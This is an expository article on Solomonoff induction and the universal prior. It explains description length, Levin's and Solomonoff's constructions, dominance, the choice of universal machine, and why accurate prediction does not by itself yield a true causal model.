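# The universal prior and Solomonoff induction as a standard for an agent's beliefs about causes

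## Sequence prediction, description length and causal models

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction from experience, published by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It considers every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program and initially gives shorter programs more weight. It reweights them as observations arrive and predicts with the weighted average. That average is a probability distribution over sequences of observations, called the universal prior. No computer can calculate it exactly, so it serves mostly as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

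Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that any prediction method can be universal in the sense that advocates of Solomonoff induction want. A further claim, which goes beyond prediction, is that a sufficiently smart agent using this method or something close to it would arrive at the true causal model of its world. Assessing this claim requires a little probability theory and theory of computation, and a definition of "causal model".

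### The prediction problem

An agent watches a sequence one symbol at a time. After seeing x_1, x_2, …, x_t, it gives a probability for each possible value of x_(t+1), then sees that symbol and repeats the process. Sterkenburg uses only the symbols 0 and 1, which loses little generality because bits can encode other data, such as a camera feed or a run of weather reports. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification and regression, two standard learning tasks, can also be converted into problems of this form. The agent only watches the sequence and does nothing that could change later symbols.

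A hypothesis is a computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. Write ν(x) for the probability, under hypothesis ν, that the observations begin with the finite sequence x. The empty sequence gets probability 1, and ν(x) must equal ν(x0) + ν(x1), because either a 0 or a 1 follows x. Division then yields the prediction for the next symbol:

ν(x_(t+1) | x_1…x_t) = ν(x_1…x_(t+1)) / ν(x_1…x_t)

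The fair-coin hypothesis gives every sequence of length t the probability 2^(-t), so the predicted probability of a 1 is always one half. The hypothesis "all 1s" gives probability 1 to the infinite sequence of 1s and probability 0 to any departure from it. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a hypothesis need only be a distribution over observations. The definition does not require an underlying mechanism, though people tend to picture one. Here μ denotes the true hypothesis, whose probabilities govern the sequence, and ν denotes a rival.

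### Bayes' rule for a list of hypotheses

Before any data the agent gives each hypothesis on its list a prior weight w(ν). The weights are positive and sum to at most 1. After the agent has seen x, Bayes' rule sets the new weight, the posterior:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

Here the mixture ξ(x) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν on the list. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It predicts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, using the current weights.

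Suppose the list contains only the fair coin, with prior weight 0.9, and "all 1s", with 0.1. The agent sees five 1s. The fair coin gives that outcome probability 1/32, so its product is 0.9/32, or about 0.028. The product for "all 1s" is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. After rescaling, "all 1s" has 78 per cent of the weight, and the agent gives probability 0.89 to another 1. After ten 1s, "all 1s" has more than 99 per cent of the weight, but a single 0 would permanently reduce its weight to zero.

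A hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the data, so the agent's list of hypotheses must include the true one. For Rathmanner and Hutter this is the only restriction on the choice of list. It favours long lists, and an agent that wants to rule nothing out needs an infinite one. Infinitely many equal positive weights do not have a finite sum, so the agent must give some hypotheses less weight than others and needs a rule for deciding which.

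### Programs and description length

Solomonoff's rule uses the length of computer programs. The theory models a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device with a fixed table of instructions and unlimited memory. A universal machine can run any program written for any other computer, once it has a fixed translation program for that computer. A laptop does something similar when it uses an emulator to run games for an old console, though its memory is limited. Some programs never stop, so for a fixed universal machine U, the notation U(p) = x means that program p makes U print x and then stop.

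A natural weight for a program is 2^(-length), the probability that tosses of a fair coin would spell it out. If every string of bits counted as a program, though, the weights would sum to infinity. The 2^n programs of length n would each weigh 2^(-n), so every length would add 1 to the total.

The solution is to allow only prefix-free programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. If 01 is valid, then 010 and 0111 are not. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains that the machine can then tell where a program ends without an outside end-of-file signal. One way to arrange this is to have an "END" command that may appear only as the last instruction. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, uses a code that works on bare bits. It puts a 0 after every bit of a string except the last, which gets a 1, so 101 becomes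 100011. This doubles the length of the string. Encoding only the string's length this way, and then copying out the string itself, adds only about 2 log n bits for a string of n bits (logarithms are base 2).

The weights of prefix-free programs sum to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) proves it geometrically, by assigning each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions begin with that program. The program 01, for example, has the interval from 1/4 to 1/2. An n-bit program has an interval of length 2^(-n), which equals its weight. Two intervals overlap only when one program is the beginning of the other, so the intervals of prefix-free programs don't overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1. A set of programs can also satisfy the inequality without being prefix-free. The set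 {0, 00} has total weight 3/4, although 0 is the beginning of 00.

The description length of an object x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p with U(p) = x. It also goes by the name of Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently of Solomonoff. (A different universal machine gives different values, but only up to a constant that is the same for every x.)

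Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, and the shortest program for it has to contain the digits themselves, which take roughly 3,300 bits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is shorter, but it isn't a complete description because it fits a vast number of other numbers too.

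Most strings, like the random number, cannot be shortened much. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n - 10 bits, against 2^n strings of n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A string's appearance doesn't show whether it can be shortened. The digits of π look patternless, but Gács points out that an algorithm of constant length can generate any number of them. This is part of why K is hard to work with. Finding a shorter program lowers the best known upper bound on K(x), but no general procedure can determine how far that bound is above K(x).

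Programs can compute hypotheses as well as strings. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities of ν to any desired accuracy, and the prior weight of ν is about 2^(-K(ν)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to write down than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. The universal prior, M, is essentially the mixture ξ of all computable hypotheses with these weights.

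### Observing and intervening

The most widely used mathematical account of causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) state it carefully in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A causal model has background variables, which vary for reasons outside the model and have a probability distribution, and variables of interest. Each variable of interest has a mechanism, a function that fixes its value from some of the other variables and the background. Drawing an arrow from every input of a mechanism to the variable it determines turns the model into a graph. Bareinboim and colleagues make the usual assumption that the arrows never form a loop.

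Observing that X = x means keeping only the cases in which X happens to equal x, with all the mechanisms unchanged. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X from outside. Formally, this means replacing the mechanism for X with the constant x, keeping every other mechanism, and recalculating the probabilities.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dice game. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces their sum X and their difference Y (the first die minus the second). A listener who hears that X is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so Y must be 0 and P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. If the announcer instead decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the report has no effect on the dice. The difference is still 0 in six of the 36 equally likely rolls, so P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6. The sum is excellent evidence about the difference but not a cause of it, because both depend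 on the same dice.

The same chapter distinguishes three kinds of question. In another of its examples, a hypothetical drug trial, each kind has a different numerical answer. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population.

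An observational question is about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Among patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone acted. If officials gave the drug to everybody, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they withheld it from everybody. The drug does harm on average, and the records look favourable only because the doctors chose their patients well.

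Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case that has already gone another way. For example, we can ask how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2 per cent, but no experiment could sample that figure directly, because we can't go back and treat the patients who died. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which are typically about the future results of an action, from counterfactual ones, which are about events that have already occurred. We can answer observational, interventional and counterfactual questions with a fully specified causal model, but only observational ones with a table of survival rates.

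### What "converging on the true causal model" could mean

The claim under examination is that a sufficiently smart agent, given enough observations, would converge on the true causal model of its world. The claim is appealing because, if the world is computable, the true hypothesis is on Solomonoff's list and starts with some positive weight, and evidence ought to favour it. Loose wording adds to the appeal, as when Rathmanner and Hutter write that the mixture "converges rapidly to the true environment", although the result they have just stated is about the mixture's predictions. "Converge" can have at least three meanings here, which differ greatly in strength.

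The weakest is *predictive convergence*, in which the agent's probability for the next observation, ξ(x_(t+1) | x_1…x_t), approaches the true probability, μ(x_(t+1) | x_1…x_t), as t grows. This happens with μ-probability 1, meaning that the sequences on which it fails have total probability zero under the true hypothesis.

*Identification* is a stronger condition. It requires the posterior weight w(μ | x_1…x_t) to approach 1, so that the agent comes to believe the true hypothesis and drops the alternatives. Such an agent also predicts well, since nearly all the weight in its average is on μ.

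*Causal recovery* is the strongest of all. The agent comes to hold the true causal model and correctly answers questions about interventions, including those nobody has ever tried. A causal model determines both observational and interventional probabilities, so an agent that has recovered the true model also has the true hypothesis.

Predictive convergence does not by itself establish either of the stronger claims, that the agent identifies the true distribution or that it recovers the true causes. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can predict well without identifying the correct distribution, which suits their practical purposes. Identifying the distribution would not be enough to recover causes either, because a hypothesis in the prediction problem assigns probabilities to what the agent will see, not to what would happen under an intervention do(X=x). An agent could therefore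 be certain of the true distribution μ and still have no answer to an interventional question. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, the observational probabilities do not determine the interventional ones. Inferring true causes from accurate prediction therefore requires further assumptions about the world or about what the agent can do in it.

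## How the universal prior is constructed

The universal prior M is only roughly a mixture of all computable hypotheses, because no program can list those hypotheses and nothing else. M can be constructed exactly in two ways. Solomonoff's construction feeds random bits to a universal machine. Leonid Levin's directly mixes a somewhat larger set of hypotheses that includes all the computable ones. Both constructions produce the same family of priors.

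### Feeding coin flips to a machine

Solomonoff's construction uses a *monotone machine*, which has an input tape that it reads in one direction, an output tape that it writes in one direction, and a work tape for everything else. The machine can't change what it has already printed, so further input can only lengthen the output. Unlike the programs that define K, its programs need not stop. A program may print 0101… forever, for example, which suits a theory about observations that may continue indefinitely.

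A machine fed a stream of fair coin flips produces random output, and the probabilities of its possible outputs define a hypothesis. A machine that copies its input gives the fair-coin hypothesis, and one that ignores its input and prints only zeros gives "all zeros". A machine that reads two flips at a time, printing 1 when both are 1s and 0 otherwise, imitates a biased coin that shows 1 a quarter of the time. For every computable hypothesis, there is a machine that produces it in this way. Levin included this result in his 1971 doctoral thesis, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010).

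To get M, the machine must be universal. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define a universal monotone machine U as one with a prefix-free set of codewords, one for every monotone machine. If the input starts with the codeword for machine T, then U runs T on the rest of the input. M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when the input consists of fair coin flips:

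M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all minimal programs p that make U's output begin with x

Counting only minimal programs avoids double counting. If the input 10110 is enough to make U print x, then 101100 and 101101 also make it print x, because U has finished printing x before it reads a sixth bit. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff therefore counts a program only if its output no longer begins with x when its last bit is removed.

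Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, justify the coin flips by indifference, arguing that an agent with no information should treat 0 and 1 as equally likely at each position in the program. The resulting probabilities depend on the code, as their own example shows. A box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the first bit of the code separates vegetables from fruit and the second separates apples from oranges, indifference about each bit gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. With a code that has one symbol per object, each object gets 1/3. For M, the universal machine serves as the code, so indifference determines M only after someone has chosen a machine.

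### A toy machine

A machine with three routines is far from universal, but it is enough to show the arithmetic. The 3-bit codeword 111 makes it copy the rest of its input, which is the fair-coin hypothesis. The 4-bit codeword 1100 makes it print zeros forever, and the 5-bit codeword 10110 makes it repeat 01 forever. Input that starts with anything else produces no output.

Suppose the agent has seen 01010101. Two minimal programs print this. One is 10110, which encodes "repeat 01" and which coin flips produce with probability 1/32. The other, which represents the fair coin, is 111 followed by the eight observed bits. It is 11 bits long, so its probability is 1/2048. The two probabilities add up to 65/2048, which is this machine's version of M(01010101), and the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of "repeat 01" over the fair coin. The next bit is certainly 0 if "repeat 01" is true and is 0 half the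 time if the coin is fair, so the agent gives a 0 the probability (64 + 1/2)/65, or about 0.992.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer from prior weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The table shows how the weights, rescaled to sum to 1, change as the bits arrive.

| Seen so far | Fair coin | All zeros | Repeat 01 | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.714 |
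| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 01 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0101 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 01010101 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.992 |

The fair coin starts four times as probable as "repeat 01" because its codeword is two bits shorter. Each bit that fits "repeat 01" halves this advantage, so the two are equally probable after two such bits. "All zeros" also starts ahead of "repeat 01", but the first 1 rules it out.

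### Missing probability

Most inputs to the toy machine produce nothing. The three codewords have a total weight of 7/32, so the coin flips begin with none of them with probability 25/32. The machine's output begins with 0 with probability 5/32 and with 1 with probability 2/32. These add up to 7/32, which is less than the empty sequence's probability of 1.

Some programs for a universal machine print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). A *semimeasure* ν is a probability assignment that may have such shortfalls. It must satisfy ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), and its value for the empty sequence must be at most 1.

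The toy machine loses probability only at the start, but Wood and colleagues prove that M loses some after every x. The fraction lost is at least c · 2^(-K(n)), where n is the length of x and c is a positive constant that depends on the machine. The proof uses a routine that runs any other program until that program has printed n bits, then stops. Every program that prints x and carries on therefore has a counterpart that prints only x and is longer by a fixed amount plus the K(n) bits needed to specify n.

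Sterkenburg sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity that arises from what a computer can do with M. He objects to reading the lost probability as the chance that the world ends and no more observations arrive, because this fits badly with the claim that bits can encode any prediction problem. If they can, the end of the world could be part of the encoded sequence.

No program can calculate M(x) exactly, but one can approximate it from below by running all possible inputs to U in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever a new minimal program has printed x, it adds that program's weight to a running total, which rises towards M(x). The total never gives an upper bound, because a program that has not printed x after a billion steps may still do so later. A function is *lower semicomputable* if some program can approximate it in this way, with lower bounds that never fall and that converge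 on the true value. A function is computable if a program can calculate it to within any chosen error.

Normalisation removes the shortfall by sharing out the lost probability at every step. Solomonoff's version sets M_norm of the empty sequence to 1 and then uses

M_norm(x0) = M_norm(x) · M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

with the corresponding formula for x1. In the toy case, 5/32 and 2/32 become 5/7 and 2/7, which is where the 0.714 in the first row of the table comes from. Normalising never lowers the probability of any sequence. Solomonoff notes that other methods exist, and prefers this one because it makes the ratio of M_norm(x) to M(x) as large as possible, which gives the smallest bound on prediction error.

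M_norm is a true probability distribution but, unlike M, it is not lower semicomputable. A better lower bound on M(x1) raises the denominator in the formula and lowers the estimate for x0, so successive estimates can move in either direction. They still converge, so M_norm has the weaker property of being *limit-computable*. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, finds M more convenient for questions about computation and M_norm more convenient for questions about probability.

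### Mixing the hypotheses directly

Levin's construction starts from a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and adds them up:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x) over all ν on the list

A program can generate the list by going through the monotone machines one by one. Each machine turns coin flips into a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some machine (leaving aside the value for the empty sequence). Levin outlined a proof of the second claim, and Sterkenburg (2015) gives a detailed one in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*. The proof takes a series of lower bounds for a semimeasure ν and builds a machine in stages. Whenever the lower bound on ν(x) rises, the machine reserves unused input strings for printing x, with a total probability that matches the rise as closely as possible. It takes them from the strings already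 reserved for x without its last bit. The inequality that defines a semimeasure guarantees that there are enough of these strings.

The same semimeasure can appear on the list many times, because different machines can produce the same probabilities. Hutter therefore defines K(ν) as the description length of ν's position on the list. The weights sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.

*Dominance* follows at once. Every term in the sum is at least 0, so dropping all of them but one cannot increase the total:

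ξ(x) ≥ 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x), for every ν on the list and every x

The constant 2^(-K(ν)) may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as x gets longer. This makes dominance a much stronger property than giving every finite sequence positive probability. The fair coin gives every finite sequence positive probability, but it doesn't dominate "all zeros". "All zeros" gives n zeros in a row probability 1, while the fair coin gives them probability 2^(-n), which falls below any fixed positive constant once n is large enough.

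### Why the list must be larger than the computable hypotheses

A list of only the computable hypotheses, whose probabilities sum to one, would be simpler. A mixture of these hypotheses exists and dominates all of them, but it isn't computable, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

No computable hypothesis dominates every computable hypothesis. Given any computable hypothesis ρ, a program can construct a sequence by computing ρ's predictions at each step and choosing a bit to which ρ assigns a probability of at most 0.6. At least one of the two bits always qualifies, and approximate values are enough to find it. After n steps, ρ assigns the resulting sequence a probability of at most 0.6^n. But the sequence is computable, so some computable hypothesis assigns it probability 1. The ratio of ρ's probability to that hypothesis's probability falls towards zero as n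 grows, so ρ doesn't dominate that hypothesis.

Levin's larger class avoids this problem. A program can list every semimeasure in the class and compute ever better lower bounds for each one. It can also approximate the weights 2^(-K(ν)) from below, since finding a shorter description only raises them. If it multiplies each semimeasure's lower bound by the lower bound on its weight and adds the products, it gets rising lower bounds for ξ. This weighted sum is also a semimeasure, so ξ belongs to the class it mixes. Putnam's argument no longer works, because a program can never determine from lower bounds on ξ(x0) and ξ(x1) which bit has a low probability.

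Weakening the requirement of full computability to lower semicomputability adds hypotheses to the list only if probabilities are also allowed to add up to less than 1. If the probabilities of all sequences of length n add up to 1, lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on any particular one. As Hutter points out, every lower semicomputable hypothesis whose probabilities add up to 1 is therefore fully computable.

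Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, examines seven classes of measures and semimeasures and asks, for every pairing, whether some member of one class dominates all members of the other. No limit-computable semimeasure dominates all the limit-computable measures, so extending the class that far also fails. Of the seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that any limit-computable semimeasure dominates, but Jürgen Schmidhuber has described a larger class that also contains its own mixture. Hutter adds that for prediction, a program must be able to at least approximate the mixture, but the mixture need not belong to its own class.

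### Two constructions, one family of priors

Mathematicians had long known that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove the stronger result that both constructions define exactly the same set of functions. Sterkenburg calls an extended version of this result a *representation theorem*.

Wood and colleagues turn a coin-flip prior into a mixture by grouping the programs according to their opening codewords. Every program that prints anything consists of the codeword for some machine T followed by an input for T. The weights of the programs that start with T's codeword and print x add up to 2^(-length of the codeword) times the probability that T prints x from coin flips. M(x) is the sum of these amounts over all machines, which is a mixture. The toy machine already had this form, so both calculations gave 0.992.

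Conversely, one can build a universal machine from a given set of weights. A weight of 3/8, for example, equals 1/4 + 1/8, so the corresponding semimeasure gets one codeword of two bits and another of three. Because the weights sum to at most 1, a converse of Kraft's inequality ensures that a prefix-free set of codewords with the required lengths exists. The two constructions differ only on the empty sequence. M gives it probability 1, because every output begins with it, while a mixture gives it less.

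The theorem equates two families of priors, and M is a different function for each choice of machine. Choosing a different universal machine in Solomonoff's construction has the same effect as choosing different weights in Levin's. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted mixture of all these priors is itself a member of the family, so averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either.

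The coin doesn't have to be fair. Sterkenburg's 2015 paper shows that input bits drawn from any computable distribution produce the same family, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. A coin that lands heads two times in three would also work. This complicates the usual description of M as a preference for short programs.

Since M is a mixture, it has the dominance property too. If T is a machine that produces ν, then M(x) is at least 2^(-length of T's codeword) · ν(x). To express this in terms of description length, consider a machine that first reads the shortest program for ν's position on the list and then imitates ν. Running it on U costs K(ν) bits plus the length of one fixed codeword, so

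M(x) ≥ c · 2^(-K(ν)) · ν(x)

where the constant c depends on U but not on ν or x. If a hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, M gives every sequence at least c · 2^(-100) times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, whether the sequence has ten bits or ten billion.

Some semimeasures outside the family also dominate everything on the list. Wood and colleagues construct one by taking any dominating semimeasure, putting a fair coin flip in front of it and halving its values to match. The new semimeasure loses no probability on the first bit, whereas every member of the family does, so it is not in the family. Young explains that a machine that always begins by printing a 0 or a 1 cannot simulate one that never prints anything, so it isn't universal in the required sense. The proof of predictive convergence needs only dominance, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the family's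 additional properties help with prediction.

### From Solomonoff to Levin and back

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models of induction. One assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. He thought the first model was probably equivalent to the other three, but wrote in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. According to Sterkenburg, another model was the mixture of computable hypotheses, and Solomonoff already observed that this mixture was not computable.

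Levin gave the exact definitions in a 1970 survey with A. K. Zvonkin and in his 1971 thesis, and Hutter notes that he thereby repaired a flaw in Solomonoff's version. Solomonoff was looking for an objective starting point for inductive inference, while Levin was interested in randomness. Because M dominates every semimeasure on the list, assuming that a sequence is a random draw from M is, in an exact sense, the weakest possible assumption of randomness about that sequence.

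Solomonoff returned to the subject in 1978 and used dominance to prove that the predictions of M converge to those of any computable μ.

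## Why the universal prior is called the limit of simplicity priors

Dominance compares M with single hypotheses. Comparing M with other priors in a similar way explains why it is called the limit of simplicity priors, which give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Statisticians apply a related idea when they penalise complicated polynomials in fitting noisy data, because a curve that passes through every point tends to predict badly. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that such methods only suit particular problems. M extends the idea to every computable hypothesis.

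### From repeating blocks to all programs

Suppose an agent considers only sequences that repeat a block of bits forever, and describes each block with the code from Gács's lecture notes, which uses two bits for every bit of the block. "Repeat 01" then takes four bits and has a prior weight of 2^(-4), or 1/16. The 2^k blocks of k bits each have weight 2^(-2k), so their total weight is 2^(-k). Adding these totals for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on gives 1.

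This prior leaves out most hypotheses, including every biased coin and patterns that never repeat, such as 01001000100001…. It is also a poor measure of simplicity. A block of 500 zeros followed by 500 ones takes 2,000 bits to describe, the same as a block of 1,000 random bits. In a language with loops, a 60-bit program might describe the orderly block, which would raise its weight from 2^(-2000) to 2^(-60). Other descriptions would get slightly longer, because a richer language needs extra bits to distinguish its commands.

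Each feature added to the language, such as coins or arithmetic, brings in new hypotheses and shortens some descriptions. The process ends with a universal language, which covers every computable hypothesis. Because a universal language can imitate any other language, adding another feature can shorten a description by at most the length of the program needed to translate that feature.

The universal prior M is a limit in the sense of a ceiling, because no computable prior exceeds it by more than a constant factor. The word "limit" is a little misleading, because simplicity priors need not settle towards M in the way that 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on settle towards 1. The weight they give a hypothesis can rise and fall as the language changes.

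### Why no computable weighting does much better

Number the hypotheses on Levin's list 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let K(i) be the description length of the number i. Let w be any rival weighting that a program can compute, with positive weights that sum to at most 1. Then there is a positive constant c, which depends on w but not on i, such that

2^(-K(i)) ≥ c · w(i) for every i

The proof turns w into a code by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each hypothesis. Hypothesis i gets a piece whose length is a fraction between w(i)/2 and w(i), because a program may only be able to approximate w(i) itself. As in the proof of Kraft's inequality, each string of bits corresponds to an interval, and every piece contains one of these intervals that is more than a quarter as long as the piece. That interval's string is the codeword for i, and it has fewer than log(1/w(i)) + 3 bits.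 The pieces don't overlap, so no codeword is the beginning of another.

A program can compute w, read a codeword and print the number whose piece contains the codeword's interval. If this program is d bits long, then the program and the codeword together describe i, so K(i) is less than log(1/w(i)) + d + 3. The inequality therefore holds with c = 2^(-(d+3)).

The reverse inequality fails for every computable w. Only finitely many hypotheses can have a w-weight of 2^(-n) or more, so a program can search the list for one whose w-weight is smaller. The fixed search program and the number n, which takes about 2 log n bits to write, are enough to describe the hypothesis it finds. Its universal weight is therefore at least a constant times 1/n². With n = 1,000, this bound is a constant times one in a million, while w gives the hypothesis less than one part in 10^301. The ratio of the universal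 weight to the w-weight increases without bound as n grows.

Multiplying both sides of the inequality by the probability that hypothesis i gives to x, and summing over all i, extends the result from weights to predictions. The mixture with universal weights gives every sequence at least c times the probability that the mixture with weights w gives it. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, concludes that essentially no other prior would allow a better guarantee, provided that a short program can compute the other prior's weights or approximate them from below. The program must be short because each extra bit in the program for w halves c. A prior whose program contains a physics textbook could beat the universal weights by an enormous factor in a world that the textbook describes.

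### How much of Occam's razor an infinite list forces

Any prior on an infinite list must give most of the list very little weight. At most ten hypotheses can have a weight of 0.1 or more, and at most a thousand can have a weight of 0.001 or more, because the weights can't total more than 1. For any positive threshold, only finitely many hypotheses can have that much weight, so their descriptions have a maximum length. Every hypothesis with a longer description has a weight below the threshold, whether or not the agent prefers simple hypotheses.

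This is a weak form of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer simpler explanations. A prior can favor longer programs throughout the first billion, as long as the weights eventually fall. If someone shuffled the weights at random, the weights of long programs would still eventually fall below any threshold. The argument also works for any other numbering of the hypotheses, however arbitrary, because it relies only on the list being infinite.

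Computable priors face a tighter constraint, because the inequality for w also puts an upper limit on w(i). If the decoding program for w takes 500 bits, a hypothesis with a description length of 10,000 bits cannot have a w-weight above 2^(-9497). A prior that favours one particular complicated hypothesis must itself be complicated, since its program has to contain most of the information that specifies the hypothesis. An agent with a simple prior must therefore doubt each complicated hypothesis, but it need not favour simple ones, because a short program can give even a very simple hypothesis a weight of 2^(-1,000,000).

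### The case from Occam and Epicurus

Rathmanner and Hutter argue for the universal weights from two old maxims. The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the data. One of his followers gave the example of seeing a dead body from far away. The observer should list every possible cause, including poison, disease and attack, so that the list contains the real one.

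Believing everything on such a list equally would make evidence useless, as Rathmanner and Hutter show with the example of a watch that reads 1 pm. The time may be 1 pm, but it could be 3 pm if the watch is two hours slow, or 10 am if a friend has put it forward as a joke. People believe the watch because the simplest explanation by far is that it is right. The weights 2^(-K) satisfy both maxims, since every computable hypothesis has positive weight and simpler ones have more. Rathmanner and Hutter call the resulting prior "completely objective".

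Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the preference for short programs from indifference. Suppose all 2^100 programs of 100 bits are equally likely. If a program uses only its first 10 bits, the other 90 can take any value, so 2^90 of the 100-bit programs behave identically to it. A program that uses 20 bits has only 2^80 such copies, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight. They see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

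The example of the carrot and the fruit showed that indifference gives different answers under different codes. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the universal prior approximately avoids this problem. Changing how one describes the hypotheses adds only a few bits to K if the change is simple for the chosen machine.

A further argument concerns hypotheses that someone invents after seeing the data, since it is hard to say in general how much credit they deserve for fitting it. The universal prior gives a hypothesis the same weight no matter when someone thinks of it, and a hypothesis that merely lists the observations has a description about as long as that of the observations themselves. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of the Earth-centred model of the planets, to which astronomers added epicycles, small extra circles, to match their observations. Each addition would have lengthened the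 model's description.

### What changing the machine does

The usual defence of K against the charge of arbitrariness is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

For the proof, let c be the length of a program that makes U imitate V. Putting this program in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so U's shortest program for x is at most c longer than V's. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction.

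The constant can matter a great deal. A 100-bit translation program allows the prior weight of a hypothesis to differ by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. If translation in the other direction takes almost no bits, the prior odds between two hypotheses can also differ by a factor of up to 2^100. If it takes another 100 bits, the odds can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, because one hypothesis can gain weight while the other loses it.

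Data can overcome such differences. If one hypothesis makes an observation twice as probable as another does, that observation doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, so a hundred such observations make up for a factor of 2^100. An agent with a camera feed can easily collect a hundred observations, but that is a lot for a scientist with twelve measurements. Observationally equivalent hypotheses give every sequence the same probability, so data never changes the odds between them, and the effect of the choice of machine is permanent.

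The constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of machines. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a natural-looking machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million random bits. On random input, U_nice prints s with probability about 2^(-1,000,000). Müller then defines U_bad, which prints s if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, U_bad drops the 1 and runs U_nice on the rest. U_bad is universal because it can do everything U_nice can, but it prints s with probability above one half.

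Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of an agent that has seen ten zeros. In the programming language Python, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros and then print 1 forever", so a prior based on Python favours another zero. In a language with different basic commands, the second program is shorter, and the prediction changes. Neth connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an emerald "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or is blue and has not been observed. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" only to someone whose language has a basic word for green.

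According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the choice of machine affects predictions only when the sequence is short. Sterkenburg replies that this depends on what is held fixed. If the two machines are fixed and the sequence grows, their description lengths per symbol approach each other, but if the sequence is fixed, choosing other machines can make the difference between the description lengths arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these priors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

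### The search for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines like U_bad as pathological, because nobody could build one without already knowing s. They restrict attention to natural machines, and suggest counting a machine as natural if a short program on an agreed reference machine can imitate it. Hutter likewise wrote in 2007 that the constant has a reasonable size for natural machines. But no agreed reference machine exists, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

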